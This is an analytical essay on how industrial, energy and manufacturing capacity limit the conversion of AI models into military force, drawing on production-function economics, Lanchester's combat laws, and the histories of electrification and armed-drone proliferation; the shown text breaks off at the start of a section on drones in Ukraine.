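# Industrial, energy and manufacturing limits on turning AI into military power

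## From holding an AI model to holding military force

An AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough computers can run. Military force consists of weapons, ammunition, fuel, communications and people trained to use them. A government that has a model may still lack these. This matters more as models spread, because if many states, companies and armed groups hold similar models, other things must determine which of them can win wars.

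Industrial capacity is the usual explanation for the gap between having an AI model and having military force. A country can produce a breakthrough design only as fast as its existing industry allows. If a model designs a better tank, someone must still cast the armour, build the engines and retool a plant that was making something else. On this view, the United States and China would keep competing over the supply of AI chips and drones even if their models were equally good, because chips and drones have to be manufactured and can't be copied like software.

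An *AI holder* is any state, company, armed group or AI system that can run a capable model for its own purposes. An *industrial filter* is a physical or organisational requirement that stops some AI holders from turning AI into military force. Examples include the need for explosives and the need for an officer corps willing to change how it fights.

### How far capable models have spread

*Model diffusion*, the spread of capable models to more holders through open release, copying, purchase or theft, was well advanced by December 2026. It is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before a given date a publicly available proprietary model had first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December the best open-weight model,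 the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in some fields that matter to armed forces. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability, but in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, had built its revenue. All these figures compare only public models, and laboratories may hold stronger ones in private, so the gap between a downloader and a leading laboratory is probably wider.

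A few months is a short lead in arms production. It could still matter a great deal in a cyberattack, because a new capability works as soon as someone runs it. If the capability is a new missile, the leader may spend its whole lead waiting for a test range.

### One weapon, from battlefield to front line

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, US Navy engineering officer Sean Lavelle divided the making of a new weapon into seven steps: battlefield observation, idea, fundamental science, engineering design, testing, manufacture and fielding. Lavelle argued that skilled human intelligence is currently the scarcest input at every step. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Lavelle defined as AI able to do anything a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection, would make that input abundant. The advantage would then pass to whoever controls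 the inputs that remain scarce.

Suppose an army's gunners report that a new enemy reconnaissance drone flies too high for their guns and costs far less than the missiles that could hit it. Two of the seven steps towards countering the drone, the idea and the engineering design, can be done almost entirely on computers. A capable model could propose a hundred interceptors overnight, simulate them and draw up the most promising. The other five steps each need something outside the model.

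The first of these is observation. Someone has to record how high the drone flies, how it turns and what happened to the missiles that missed, then send those records to the computers where the model runs. Without new records from the front, the model would keep working from outdated information. Lavelle therefore ranks satellite communications among the top priorities for investment, and wants every flight, infantry patrol and submarine mission to send its data to an American data centre within seconds.

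Lavelle's historical case is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported that early versions lacked range and performed poorly at altitude, and engineers responded by fitting the Merlin engine. Lavelle uses the case to show the value of feedback, but it also shows the value of factories. The American firm Packard was already building Merlins under licence, so a production line was ready to supply engines for the redesigned aircraft.

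The next step is fundamental science, if the design calls for any. An interceptor that depends on a new propellant needs a laboratory to synthesise the propellant and measure how it burns, because a model cannot use reasoning to replace data that nobody has collected. The country then builds prototypes and tests them in wind tunnels, high-temperature chambers and firing ranges. The number of these facilities limits how many designs it can prove in a year, however many its models produce.

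Lavelle expects the worst delay in manufacturing. Plants have to rearrange their assembly lines, find raw materials and hire skilled workers, and Lavelle thought general-purpose robots were still too clumsy for much of the work on high-grade weapons. The essay dates from soon after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and its judgement about robots is the part most likely to be overtaken by later progress, especially if robot-run factories learn to build more of themselves. Lavelle's proposed remedy does not depend on robots. Governments should place steady orders for large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons, so that plants change products every year and stay practised at it. They should also move money from maintaining old equipment to making new equipment, and build up production of uncrewed vehicles before the software to run them is ready.

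Fielding, the last step, means getting the interceptor to units that know how to use it. Armed forces have long been slow at this.

### Evidence that the bottleneck moves

Lavelle's argument rests on reasoning and one historical case. Civilian research now provides some data, since scientists also have to move from ideas on a computer to physical experiments. *AI in Science* (2026), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, draws on about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week on average. Delays had shifted to physical experiments and the checking of results. The scientists also reported a backlog of untested hypotheses, which is roughly what one would expect if ideas were arriving faster than laboratories could test them.

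A second study is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. That figure partly reflects the product, since people naturally bring text to a chat program. They also argue that faster work on some tasks may do little for science as a whole while other essential tasks remain slow. The same argument applies directly to weapons.

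Neither study looked at a weapons programme, and there are two reasons to expect the military delay to be shorter than Lavelle suggests. First, better simulation should reduce the number of physical tests a design needs, even if it never removes the last few. Second, the model's holder chooses what to build. An army that wants an interceptor quickly can tell the model to use only motors, batteries and explosives already on sale, and so skip the fundamental science and much of the retooling. This interceptor will be worse than the ideal one, but it may be good enough. Much of the military interest in small drones comes from this possibility, though how far an army can rely on it depends on who makes the parts.

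There is also a reason to expect the delay to be longer. Lavelle follows a single weapon, and a war consumes thousands of many kinds at once. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) breaks a country's "conversion capacity", its ability to turn resources into usable forces, into four parts:

- the wider economy, including public finances, labour and energy;
- the resilience of the sectors that supply the arms industry;
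- the arms industry itself;
- logistics, which covers transport, repair, spare parts and the replacement of losses.

The paper also distinguishes nominal capacity from expandable capacity, a difference that is easy to miss in peacetime. A shell factory may have a rated output that it cannot reach once a foreign supplier restricts exports, or once every ally orders the same ingredient in the same month. An AI model can help find such weak points, but it cannot make up for a missing chemical unless someone has a plant that can produce a substitute.

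### Delay, ceiling or closure

People who agree that industry matters can still disagree about how much follows from it. The claim has three versions of increasing strength, and people often cite evidence for the weakest to support the other two.

The mildest version of the claim is that weak industry only delays the holder of an AI model, who gets the same weapons as the leaders, but later. Lavelle's seven steps support this version well, but no stronger one. The essay is advice to the United States on what to build, which would make little sense if industrial capacity were fixed, and a middle-sized state could follow most of it. Delay can still be fatal if war comes before the holder catches up.

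A stronger version of the claim is that industry caps how much military force a holder can build, however long it waits. A country of five million people with excellent models might design a very good bomber but never be able to afford a fleet. A group that buys its drone motors abroad can expand its drone force only as far as the seller allows. The claim holds only if the missing input is scarce and nothing can replace it. Both conditions vary greatly between inputs. Camera drones are for sale almost anywhere, but very few suppliers will sell a nuclear submarine.

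The strongest version is that industry permanently prevents new countries from joining the group of decisive powers. Present differences in factory output cannot establish this, because countries have industrialised quickly before and others could do so again. The leaders' advantage would have to keep growing, or they would have to be able to stop others from catching up. The mechanism usually proposed is an *industrial explosion*, in which AI-run robots and factories build more robots and factories, so that growth in physical production accelerates rapidly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a version of the argument in which authoritarian countries might expand their industrial base faster than democracies, by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules, and power could then shift towards them, "perhaps decisively". *The three main doctrines on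 the future of AI* (2025) collects bolder statements, including the view of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a lead of mere months could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

These arguments are about a possible future, and growth fast enough to put the leader out of reach would also be fast enough for another country to take the lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes such a change, in which the countries that save and build fastest overtake the rest. The group of leading powers would close to newcomers only if its current members grew fastest or used an early lead to hold others back.

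### What "decisive" means

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "decisive". A force that could never land troops in California may be quite enough to settle a border war. Three tests separate the main senses:

- **The great-power test:** being able to sustain a long, large war against the United States or China.
- **The regional test:** being able to defeat a neighbour or regional rival.
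- **The denial test:** being able to stop a stronger power from winning at a price it will accept.

The great-power test requires endurance but not conquest because of an argument by the political scientist James Fearon in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon argues that even a state with enormous AI-driven advantages in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. It would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a defence that stopped every missile. The defender could thwart both in many ways, including decoys, random movement, computers cut off from outside networks and other means of delivery. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation under real conditions. Lavelle's testing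 step is therefore most severe here, since no test range can prove in advance that a disarming strike would work.

Fearon and Aschenbrenner contradict each other on this point. Aschenbrenner's side can point to a scenario in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* in which robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. That would ease the shortage of interceptors, but the attacker still would not know whether the system worked, and would lose cities if it did not. Fearon's position looks stronger for any period in which the defender still has time to adapt. If it is right, no AI holder meets the standard of conquering a nuclear-armed great power, so that standard cannot distinguish among them.

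The regional test is relative, so no fixed level of output satisfies it. A state with one ammunition plant may pass against a neighbour with none, then fail a year later when a patron starts shipping shells to that neighbour. Delay matters most for this test, because regional wars can begin and end before a slower rival has retooled.

Under the denial test, the weaker side has to inflict more harm than the stronger side will accept for victory. The attacker will accept little harm when the stakes are small or its government is fragile. Some ways to inflict that much harm need little industry. A state may already have nuclear weapons, and AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, which is Fearon's main worry about it. However, a group that can cause mass death can't necessarily stop an invasion.

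The claim that only the United States, China and a few others can be decisive is therefore easiest to defend under the great-power test. There it is close to true by definition, because a long war against a giant industrial economy is largely a contest of industrial output. The claim is more informative, but also more open to doubt, when extended to regional wars and to denial, where a modest supply of the right weapons might be enough. In those cases, the question is whether a better AI model can make up for having fewer weapons.

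## When a shortage of factories cancels an advantage in AI

Whether better AI models can make up for fewer weapons depends on whether AI and factories are complements or substitutes. Two inputs are *complements* if more of one adds little without the other, like rifles and ammunition, and *substitutes* if one can replace the other, like a sentry and a camera. If AI and factories are complements, an army with excellent models and one small ammunition plant soon gains almost nothing from better models. If they are substitutes, the army can keep improving its models to make up for the small plant.

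Economists describe such combinations with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one, applied here to military force, is:

F = [aA^r + (1−a)K^r]^(1/r)

F is force, A is AI capability and K is physical capacity, meaning factories, energy, materials and the weapons they produce. The weight on AI is a, a number between 0 and 1, and r sets how well one input replaces the other. Economists usually express r as the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1−r). *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which applies the same kind of formula to AI and workers in developing economies, defines this elasticity as how easily firms can switch between the two when their relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like engines and airframes. The inputs are complements below 1 and substitutes above it.

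### An illustrative example

Suppose one AI holder has superb models and almost no industry (A = 100, K = 1), while another is moderately strong in both (A = 10, K = 10). AI and industry have equal weight, so a = 0.5. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a unit for measuring either input.

With r = −1, the first holder's force is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or 1.98, and the balanced holder's force is 10. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes F = √(AK), and both forces equal 10. The table extends the example to other values of r.

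| Elasticity | r | Force of the AI-rich holder (A = 100, K = 1) | Force of the balanced holder (A = 10, K = 10) | Most force possible with K = 1, however high A rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.35 | 10 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 5.33 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.25 | 10 | no limit |

When r is below 0, a fixed amount of industry puts a ceiling on force. At an elasticity of 0.5, the AI-rich holder's force can never exceed 2. At 0.8, the holder can overtake its rival, but only with an A of about 4,100. In this example, overtaking is possible only when the elasticity is above about 0.77. Complementary inputs alone therefore don't guarantee that weak industry will keep the holder behind. The elasticity must also be low enough to put the ceiling below the force rivals can field.

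If models spread evenly, so that both holders have A = 100 while their industry stays at 1 and 10, the one with more industry is stronger at every value of r, because industry is the only remaining difference. It has about nine times the force at r = −1, about three times at r = 0 and only 1.4 times at r = 0.5, so its lead is overwhelming only when AI is a poor replacement for industry.

The formula also leaves out A's dependence on K. Models need manufactured chips, so a shortage of K can hold down A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that helps to build better AI, notes that slow growth in computing power could hold back AI research if computing power and model capability are strong complements.

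### Weak links in the civilian economy

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth disagree over much the same parameter. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the economy as a long list of tasks that either people or machines can do. Every task is a "weak link", meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. If output of every task but one were infinite, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

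Their baseline elasticity between tasks is 0.3. They base it on studies of how easily machines replace workers, including a survey with a mean estimate of 0.3 and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also move a task from workers to machines, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

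Computers provide a second kind of evidence. When an input gets cheaper, its share of total spending rises if it replaces other inputs easily, because buyers use so much more of it, and falls if it replaces them poorly. In American private business, the share of income paid to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Charles Jones's example of a desktop machine that has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, though its user is not 100 million times more productive.

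Jones and Tonetti also calculated that if American firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks, while improving them at the same tasks added little. By analogy, an army that uses ever better models only for planning should expect small returns. It would gain more by also using AI for machining, inspection and repair.

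The forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation continues to spread. If AI follows the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to this assumption about weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner. Growth this fast is possible even with a low elasticity. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads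 fast enough.

Economists have not settled the elasticity of substitution for AI, even in civilian work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth models usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, but estimates of the elasticity between computing power and human researchers range from no substitution to easy substitution. No direct estimates exist for Latin America, so *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* tries values from 0.8 to 1.6 between AI and formal workers, on both sides of the dividing line of 1.

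The figures of 0.3 to 0.7 measure how easily machines and workers substitute for each other in a civilian economy, while the military question is how easily software can substitute for factories and explosives. The figures therefore make a low elasticity in war plausible but don't establish it. If they did carry over to war, the AI-rich holder in the example could never catch up.

In war, an enemy can break weak links deliberately, which rarely happens in commerce. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones warns that where a chain depends on every link, damage to one can cause large losses, for example if someone uses a powerful model to hack the financial system. The need for complementary inputs therefore makes it harder for a country with an AI advantage but little industry to build its own forces, but easier for it to disable another country's, for example by attacking the one chemical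 plant that a large arms industry depends on.

### Numbers against quality in battle

Military analysts have a separate theory of how far quality can replace quantity. The British engineer F. W. Lanchester published it in 1916. Suppose B blue units fight R red ones, each blue unit destroys β red units per hour, and each red unit destroys ρ blue ones. Then:

dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB

Each side's losses depend on how many enemy units are shooting. Dividing one side's loss equation by the other's and integrating shows that βB² − ρR² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, red must run out of units first. Each side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units times the *square* of their number. Under this rule, called Lanchester's square law, a side with a third of the enemy's numbers needs units nine times as good to break even.

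In Lanchester's model of combat, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives an example in which one side has twice as many units and the other has units three times as effective. The larger side wins because doubling its numbers multiplies its strength by four, which is more than the other side's factor of three.

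A RAND report, described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, applies the law to AI. Its historical example is the German Me 262 of 1945, the first operational jet fighter, which was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51. Three times as many P-51s would have cancelled that advantage. In the report's modern version, 950 simple drones defeat 300 autonomous jets that are each nine times as lethal. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, slightly less than the drones' 950², or 902,500.

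McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, reports that an article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, cited the square law in March 2026 to argue for winning with large swarms of cheap drones.

If AI supplies quality and industry supplies numbers, the square law gives the balanced holder in the earlier example a strength of 10 × 10², or 1,000, and the AI-rich holder only 100 × 1², or 100. In the terms of the production function, the elasticity is 1, with extra weight on numbers, so a large enough gain in quality could still make up for weak industry unless quality itself has a limit. The RAND researchers think it does, and suggest that nine to one is about the best quality advantage any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. If they are right, no AI model could make up for being outnumbered by much more than three to one in this kind of battle.

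Lanchester's square law assumes that every unit can reach the enemy, aims at a particular target and moves to a new one after each kill. It also assumes that the units on each side are alike and that their effectiveness never changes. Real battles may not meet these conditions. When gunners fire into an area without seeing their targets, for example, Lanchester's linear law applies instead. Strength is then quality times numbers, without the square, so threefold quality offsets a threefold disadvantage in numbers.

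Tactics can also change the result. In MacKay's example, the smaller, better force loses if it fights the whole enemy at once, but wins with nearly 60% of its units left if it can fight two equal halves of the enemy one after the other. MacKay also describes a few very effective units fighting a crowd. The few find targets easily, while most of the crowd cannot use its weapons against them, so the fight is at first closer to the linear law. An AI holder with a small force would want to create these conditions.

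### What tests against real battles found

The best-known success of the square law is Iwo Jima in 1945. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*, refitted the law to the daily number of American troops in action and found that it explained 99.4% of the variation. The fit implies that each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American, which is unsurprising for troops in caves and bunkers. But 54,000 Americans landed against 21,500 defenders, a ratio of 2.5. Under the law that ratio counts as its square, a little over six, which is more than the defenders' advantage in effectiveness. Another 19,000 Americans arrived within the first week.

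This is weaker support than it looks. The linear law explained 90% of the same variation, and a "logarithmic" law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size, explained 94%. Nobody has daily figures for Japanese losses, so Stymfal had to rely on the defenders' starting strength and their near-total destruction. Japanese effectiveness also varied widely from day to day and tended to fall, whereas Lanchester assumed it would stay constant.

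Other battles fit Lanchester's laws less well. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit a single square law with constant effectiveness. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, rejected both the square and linear laws for that campaign. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, concluded that none of the basic laws fitted either battle well or consistently fitted better than the others.

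Lanchester meant his theory to apply to air combat, but the evidence there is mixed. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) found that British losses rose slightly faster than the number of German sorties, roughly as the square law predicts. But German losses also rose with the number of German sorties, whereas under the law they should depend on the number of British sorties.

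One explanation, which *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Dupuy Institute, 2018) attributes to an analyst named Willard, is that a large battle consists of many small fights. Some follow the square law and others the linear law, so the battle as a whole should follow a mixture of the two. On this evidence, the rule that it takes nine times the quality to offset three times the numbers is a reasonable warning about open battles between concentrated forces, but a poor general guide to how far AI can make up for a shortage of industry.

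### How AI could stretch a small industrial base

So far K has been fixed, but a holder with good models can try to get more force out of the same factories. It might redesign a weapon to avoid a scarce part, reduce the number of castings a foundry scraps, or pick targets whose loss hurts the enemy more. Each of these has the same effect as a larger K.

In the example with r = −1, if AI lets the holder with K = 1 do what used to take K = 5, that holder's force rises from 1.98 to 9.5, almost level with the balanced holder's 10. Raising A from 100 to infinity would have added only 0.02. When the inputs are strong complements, the best use of AI is therefore to save the scarce input.

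Redesign is probably the most promising route. Jones and Tonetti allow for it in their model through "new procedures", such as the change from ploughing with an ox to ploughing with a satellite-guided tractor. The task is still essential but needs different inputs. The RAND researchers see something similar in aircraft, where a robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and can be stored for years like a missile. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. For the same money, a country could field 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, and under the square law each could be about 22 times less effective without any loss of fighting strength.

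Such savings are limited, however. An army that already hits with one shot in five can gain at most fivefold from better aim, and how much AI guidance improves drones' hit rates has to be measured. Armies must also find their targets, and the RAND researchers expect them to use AI for hiding as well, by running swarms of decoys, faking radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead.

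Rivals can copy the savings. If the balanced holder also gets five times as much out of its factories, its force rises from 10 to 16.7, and it is well ahead again. Cheap robotic aircraft may favour large industrial countries, since a country that can build 100,000 aircraft gains more from a simple design than one that can build 500. AI-driven savings help a weakly industrialised holder catch up only if it finds them first or needs just enough force to pass the denial test.

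### What would reveal the value of r

There is no accepted estimate of r for AI capability and physical military capacity. The nearest research is on military personnel. *Capital-Labour Substitution in UK Armed Forces* (MacDonald, 2006) estimated the elasticity of substitution between British military personnel and other military inputs, and found that it is likely to be a small positive number, much lower than earlier estimates suggested. This fits the view that military inputs are complements, but we can infer little from it about software.

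*The military production function* (Hildebrandt, 1999) examines ways to estimate how military output depends on inputs, two of which would suit AI. One uses historical data, as an earlier estimate based on the Vietnam War did. The other runs a large simulation many times and summarises how its results change with the inputs. Simulations are cheaper and safer, but their results reflect their designers' assumptions about how well AI works.

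The most informative data would come from units that differ in both AI and supplies, because estimating r requires seeing how the gain from AI changes as supplies run short. Suppose a better model raises the effectiveness of a well-supplied brigade by 30%. If it also adds 30% to a brigade that is short of shells, r is about 0. If it adds only 5% there, r is negative and the shortage is cancelling most of the advantage in AI. If it adds more than 30%, r is positive and AI is substituting for shells.

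Military budgets could offer a rougher test, like the one Jones and Tonetti applied to computers. If AI keeps getting cheaper and its share of military spending falls, that would suggest that AI and other military inputs are complements. A rising share would suggest that they are substitutes. But governments buy weapons for political as well as military reasons, so the evidence would be much noisier than in private business.

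The effects of software and ammunition are hard to separate in battlefield data because rich armies tend to have both good software and plentiful ammunition. Enemies also change their behaviour once they meet a new weapon, which complicates the comparison further. The answer will also depend on the mission and the period. A gun crew that runs out of shells this week cannot replace them with better software. Over five years, its army might replace most of its guns with a weapon designed around parts it can get, and over longer periods AI-run robots might increase K.

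## What electrification and the first armed drones showed

Nobody has measured how far AI can replace industry in war, but two earlier technologies offer a partial test. Countries with strong electrical industries gained the most militarily from electricity. Armed drones spread to dozens of less wealthy countries, although two scholars had expected, for similar reasons, that they would stay with rich ones.

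### Why electricity favoured industrial countries

A *general-purpose technology* is one, such as electricity or computing, that improves many sectors and needs many follow-on inventions. Some scholars expect these technologies to narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, because private firms develop them at fairly low cost and sell them widely. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), argued that they can widen it instead. Their theory has four parts:

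- A general-purpose technology improves many military activities, from signalling to supply, and its effect is the sum of all these improvements.
- The largest effects take decades, because users need complementary inventions, new skills and different ways of organising work.
- Much of the benefit is indirect, since the technology makes civilian industry more productive and so able to produce more weapons.
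- The armed forces that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology.

Electricity is their main case. It gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, wireless and electric firing of guns, rather than the war-winning weapon many observers had expected in the late nineteenth century. In 1896 one publication had predicted electric rays of destruction. The dreadnought, the leading battleship of the early twentieth century, combined several of these electrical technologies. Its long-range gunnery depended on electrical range finders and communications, which let officers direct all the heavy guns from one place.

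These changes came slowly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless by 1900, but the Royal Navy's global network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. Part of the delay was organisational. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

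American factories were also slow to electrify, and did not do so on a large scale until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions. Electric motors on individual machines then helped to make mass production possible, and during the Second World War American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electricity was only one cause of that output, and we can't tell from this case how large a cause it was. Broader support comes from the political scientist Michael Beckley, who found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively across hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987.

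The fourth part of the theory matters most here, and the evidence for it comes from comparing Britain with Russia. At Tannenberg in 1914 the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers, helped by detailed knowledge of Russian marching orders. The Russians lacked people who knew how to encrypt messages. They also lacked signalling equipment, with only 25 telephones in one of their two main armies there.

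The Russian military had tried hard to electrify. It had trained scientists, sponsored research and subsidised domestic firms. Its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russian industry bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad, and could not make them when the war cut off imports. Russia did not match Britain's 1910 electricity production per head until 1930.

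Russia was also poorer than Britain, which alone might explain the gap. Ding and Dafoe therefore compared the two countries' submarines, a narrower technology that needed a smaller pool of skills. Russia did much better here. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its Bars class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 for British submarines there. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines, so its electrical weakness affected both technologies. It also covers only two countries.

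### What the electrical case implies for AI

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more through communications, intelligence, decision support, logistics and more efficient factories than through autonomous weapons. An armed force would therefore need many competent AI engineers more than a few star researchers. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the slow period could last until around the 2050s.

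That date is the weakest part of the argument. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did. The delay should also be shorter for AI than for electricity because AI models can write much of the software that adapts them to a new job, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. AI models still can't make up for a shortage of electrical transformers or overcome senior officers' reluctance to share authority.

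The Russian case is better evidence about how widely a country can apply a new technology. Russia, with its weak industrial base, produced good mines and respectable submarines but could not equip its whole army with electrical communications. A country with advanced AI but weak industry might likewise do a few things well. That would be little use in a long war against a great power, but it could be enough to deny victory to an invader.

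### Why drones were supposed to stay with rich countries

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that effective drones are hard to build and use. They disagreed with the many analysts in the 2010s who thought drones would be cheap and simple enough to give poor countries advanced military power.

To build one, a country needs laboratories, test sites, production facilities and experience that firms can't easily borrow from other fields. The article examined reconnaissance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such systems. France, for example, had funded several programmes since the late 1990s to imitate American and Israeli long-range surveillance drones, the two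 scholars recounted in The Diplomat. All of them failed, and in 2013 France decided to buy the American Reaper.

Drones and the rest of a modern air force were strong complements, because using a drone takes organisation and infrastructure. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, estimated that a single high-end drone, such as a Reaper or the larger Global Hawk, needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. In the 2003 Iraq war the Global Hawk flew 3% of surveillance missions and helped track and destroy 40% of Iraqi tanks. It could do so only because satellites carried its images, command centres processed them and fighter jets attacked the tanks. Most countries have no communications satellites, and Gilli and Gilli thought such countries could not operate drones much beyond 100 km.

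They concluded that only the wealthiest and most advanced countries would field drones able to affect the global distribution of military power, and that drone strikes would not proliferate. They considered Turkish and Iranian drones unreliable. They wrote that wars between states fought with drones were not viable in the near future, and that armed groups would get more for their money from mortars and car bombs. They were more cautious in an earlier draft, whose conclusion Anderson (2014) quoted in *Readings*. There they limited the forecast to the short term and allowed that a breakthrough might make drones cheaper and easier to build.

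### How the forecast turned out

The forecast about building drones was the first to prove wrong. China was already exporting them, and delivered 163 strike-capable drones abroad between 2008 and 2018, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*. In 2016 Turkey was still trying to buy the Reaper. By 2021 it had overtaken China as the world's largest supplier, according to the *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, an American defence think tank. The dataset lists 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65% of them and the United States 8%.

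By March 2025, 48 states operated armed medium-altitude drones such as the Reaper and Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, according to *Armed Drone Proliferation* (Cole, 2025), a report for the monitoring group Drone Wars UK. The group's later survey, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), found that 24 countries had obtained their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Iran also became an exporter. US officials reported in 2022 that it had supplied armed drones to Russia, which used them against Ukraine.

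France tried to match the best American and Israeli surveillance aircraft, while Turkey succeeded with a drone that, according to Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024), generally costs less or performs better than its rivals. Two orders listed by Drone Wars UK suggest the difference in price. Croatia agreed to pay around $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or about $16 million each. Germany ordered eight American SeaGuardians, from the same family as the Reaper, for €1.9 billion, or nearly €240 million each. The contracts may cover different equipment and services, but the gap is large enough that many more governments can afford the TB2.

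The forecast about using drones was more accurate. Iraq received between four and eight Chinese CH-4 drones in 2015. In 2019, a US military report suggested that only one still worked, because of crashes and maintenance problems. Jordan was unhappy with its six CH-4s and put them up for sale. Indonesia spent at least seven years developing its own drone, cancelled it in 2022 and then bought Turkish ones.

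Other buyers avoided these difficulties by importing skills along with the aircraft. Kenyan and Malaysian crews trained in Turkey. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them in combat against Armenia that autumn, so soon that Drone Wars UK suspects Turkish contractors were flying them. In 2014, Anderson had predicted a similar arrangement, in which most buyers would in effect lease access to someone else's network. Such an arrangement can get a country past an industrial filter for one war, if the supplier wants that country to win.

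Armed groups also used drones more than the 2016 forecast implied. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon*, the Islamic State and al-Qaida were already arming commercial drones by the mid-2010s and used them for surveillance, propaganda and dropping bombs. Iran later supplied loitering munitions to Hezbollah and the Houthis. The comparison with mortars and car bombs was still reasonable. *Drone usage by militant groups* (2018) found that whether a group used drones depended heavily on the conflict's setting, the group's aims and its capacity to adopt the technology.

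### Large drones and cheap ones

The war in Ukraine made the difference between drone types much clearer. An essay in War on the Rocks, based on the CNAS report *Evolution Not Revolution*, found that drones had given both sides affordable capabilities on an unprecedented scale. Drones made it hard to concentrate forces, surprise the enemy or attack.

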